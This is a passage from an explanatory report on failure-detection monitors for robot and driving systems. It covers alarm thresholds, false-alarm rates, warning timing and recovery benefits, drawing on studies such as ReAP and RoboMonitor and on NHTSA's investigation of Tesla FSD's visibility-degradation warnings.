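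A threshold set under old conditions can produce many more false alarms under new ones. Lee and Har set theirs so that at most 5% of successful runs in familiar conditions would trigger an alarm. On the difficult set with moved objects, the published results imply that the monitor caught at least 40% of failures and raised no alarm on at least 40% of successes. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 0.613, so the false-alarm rate must have been between 17% and 60%.

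Sentinel's threshold for the chair came from only ten successful runs. By the ranking argument used for environments, even if the threshold were set at the highest of the ten scores, the next successful run would have a 9% chance of scoring above it.

### Whether the warning came in time

Many papers report how far into a run the alarm came. For the failures that Lee and Har's monitor detected in simulation, the alarm came 56% of the way through on average, compared with 49% for action sampling. Such figures do not show whether the alarm came before the failure. If a robot drops a cup a fifth of the way through a run and then moves about until the time limit, an alarm at the halfway point looks reasonably early but comes long after the drop.

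Liu and colleagues compared the timing of ReAP's alarms with the start of each failure, which they estimated by applying a vision-language model to recorded images. These start times are therefore approximate. On average, the alarms came before the failure by 8.1% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π₀, or about 43 and 24 of the 535 time steps in a failed run. The averages include only detected failures, and some individual alarms may have come too late.

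A more accurate monitor can still raise its alarms too late. On the OpenVLA runs, a monitor called FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP (0.808 compared with 0.770), but its alarms came almost half the length of the run after the estimated start of the failure. That delay would make FIPER a poor choice for stopping a robot, though it might be the better one for sorting recordings afterwards.

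Sentinel raised its alarms on the real chair after 9.6 seconds on average. It detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer each query, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit someone, so Sentinel detects erratic movements by comparing plans, which is faster.

RoboMonitor's tests give more direct evidence about timing because the robot acted on the warnings. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, and a detected failure started a recovery procedure that engineers had prepared in advance. On the real robot, 13 of 15 recoveries succeeded. The robot did not complete five of its 40 runs, which matches the three failures the monitor missed plus the two failed recoveries. The warnings came early enough to correct a missed or dropped reel, but the test does not show whether they would come in time to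 prevent a collision.

### The US investigation of Tesla's warning system

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a warning system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is already in use on public roads. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began removing radar from this task in mid-2021 and added a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor.

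NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

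In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, fog or dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In its summary opening the second stage, NHTSA raises the same concern about both the original warning system and an updated version. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

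Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

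In April 2025, Tesla publicly described a different remedy, a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks for the tests behind this technique and a list of the software and hardware versions that use it. NHTSA also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's reply was due by 12 August 2026.

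It is still unclear whether the degradation detection system is a learned uncertainty estimator. In the July letter, NHTSA asks about two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and requests the size of their training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the classification thresholds. These questions suggest a trained classifier but do not confirm it. Even if the system is learned, unfamiliar inputs may not have caused the crashes. NHTSA describes the conditions as relatively common, so the cause could also be a badly chosen threshold, a late alert or information that the cameras never captured.

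The nine crashes also cannot show how often the system fails to warn drivers in time. If these were the only failures, the failure rate would be 0.9% over 1,000 encounters with dangerous visibility, but 45% over 20. A successful warning may leave no crash to report, so NHTSA needs Tesla's driving records to estimate the rate. In its letter, NHTSA asks for counts of correct and false warnings, and for the time between the first appearance of an obscuring condition, its detection, the alert and FSD handing over control.

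NHTSA is also examining whether drivers notice the alerts. According to the letter, an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The agency is also examining whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards. It still describes the defect as "alleged". It has not been shown whether better warnings would have prevented the crashes, or how well the updated system works.

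### From an alarm to a safe response

Laboratory tests often leave out what happens after an alarm. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on a real robot but let it continue, and Lee and Har analysed recorded runs of their own robot. This allows a fair comparison of monitors, because each one receives the same images and each run has a known outcome. But in use, an alarm changes what the robot does next. If an arm stops halfway through a grasp, the policy must continue from a position that may be rare in its training data. The monitor's threshold may also be wrong for that position if engineers set it using uninterrupted runs.

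The benefit of an alarm depends on how well the response works. In ReAP's test with OpenVLA, 75 of 150 runs succeeded without any intervention. The monitor would stop 83 runs, 62 that failed and 21 that succeeded, and let the other 54 successful runs continue. If a recovery procedure then completes a share s of the stopped runs, the robot completes 54 + 83s tasks.

| Share of recoveries that succeed | Tasks completed out of 150 |
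|---|---|
| 0% (the robot only stops) | 54 |
| 25% | 75 |
| 50% | 96 |
| 87% (as in RoboMonitor's test on the real robot) | 126 |

The monitor increases the number of completed tasks only if more than about 25% of recoveries succeed. With π₀, which had three false alarms, the threshold is about 6%. The calculation assumes that recovery is equally likely to succeed after a correct alarm and a false one. It also counts only completed tasks, so stopping could still be worthwhile at a lower recovery rate if a failure might injure someone.

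Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not account for this difference in harm. A monitor can score well by catching many dropped cups while missing the one movement that would hit a person. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of severe failures, engineers would need to observe 299 severe failures and have the monitor catch all of them. Most robot tests produce fewer than 299 failures of any kind, and most of those are minor.

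A safe response may also have to begin before anyone knows whether a failure will occur. A robot arm can usually stop and wait, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway creates a new danger. In the fog example, the driver cannot stop within 60 metres from 30 metres per second, however good the obstacle detector is. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 30 metres while the driver reacts and another 16 metres while braking, so it can stop in time. If the car slows down gradually as visibility falls, a later obstacle warning can still be useful, and a false alarm only delays the driver.
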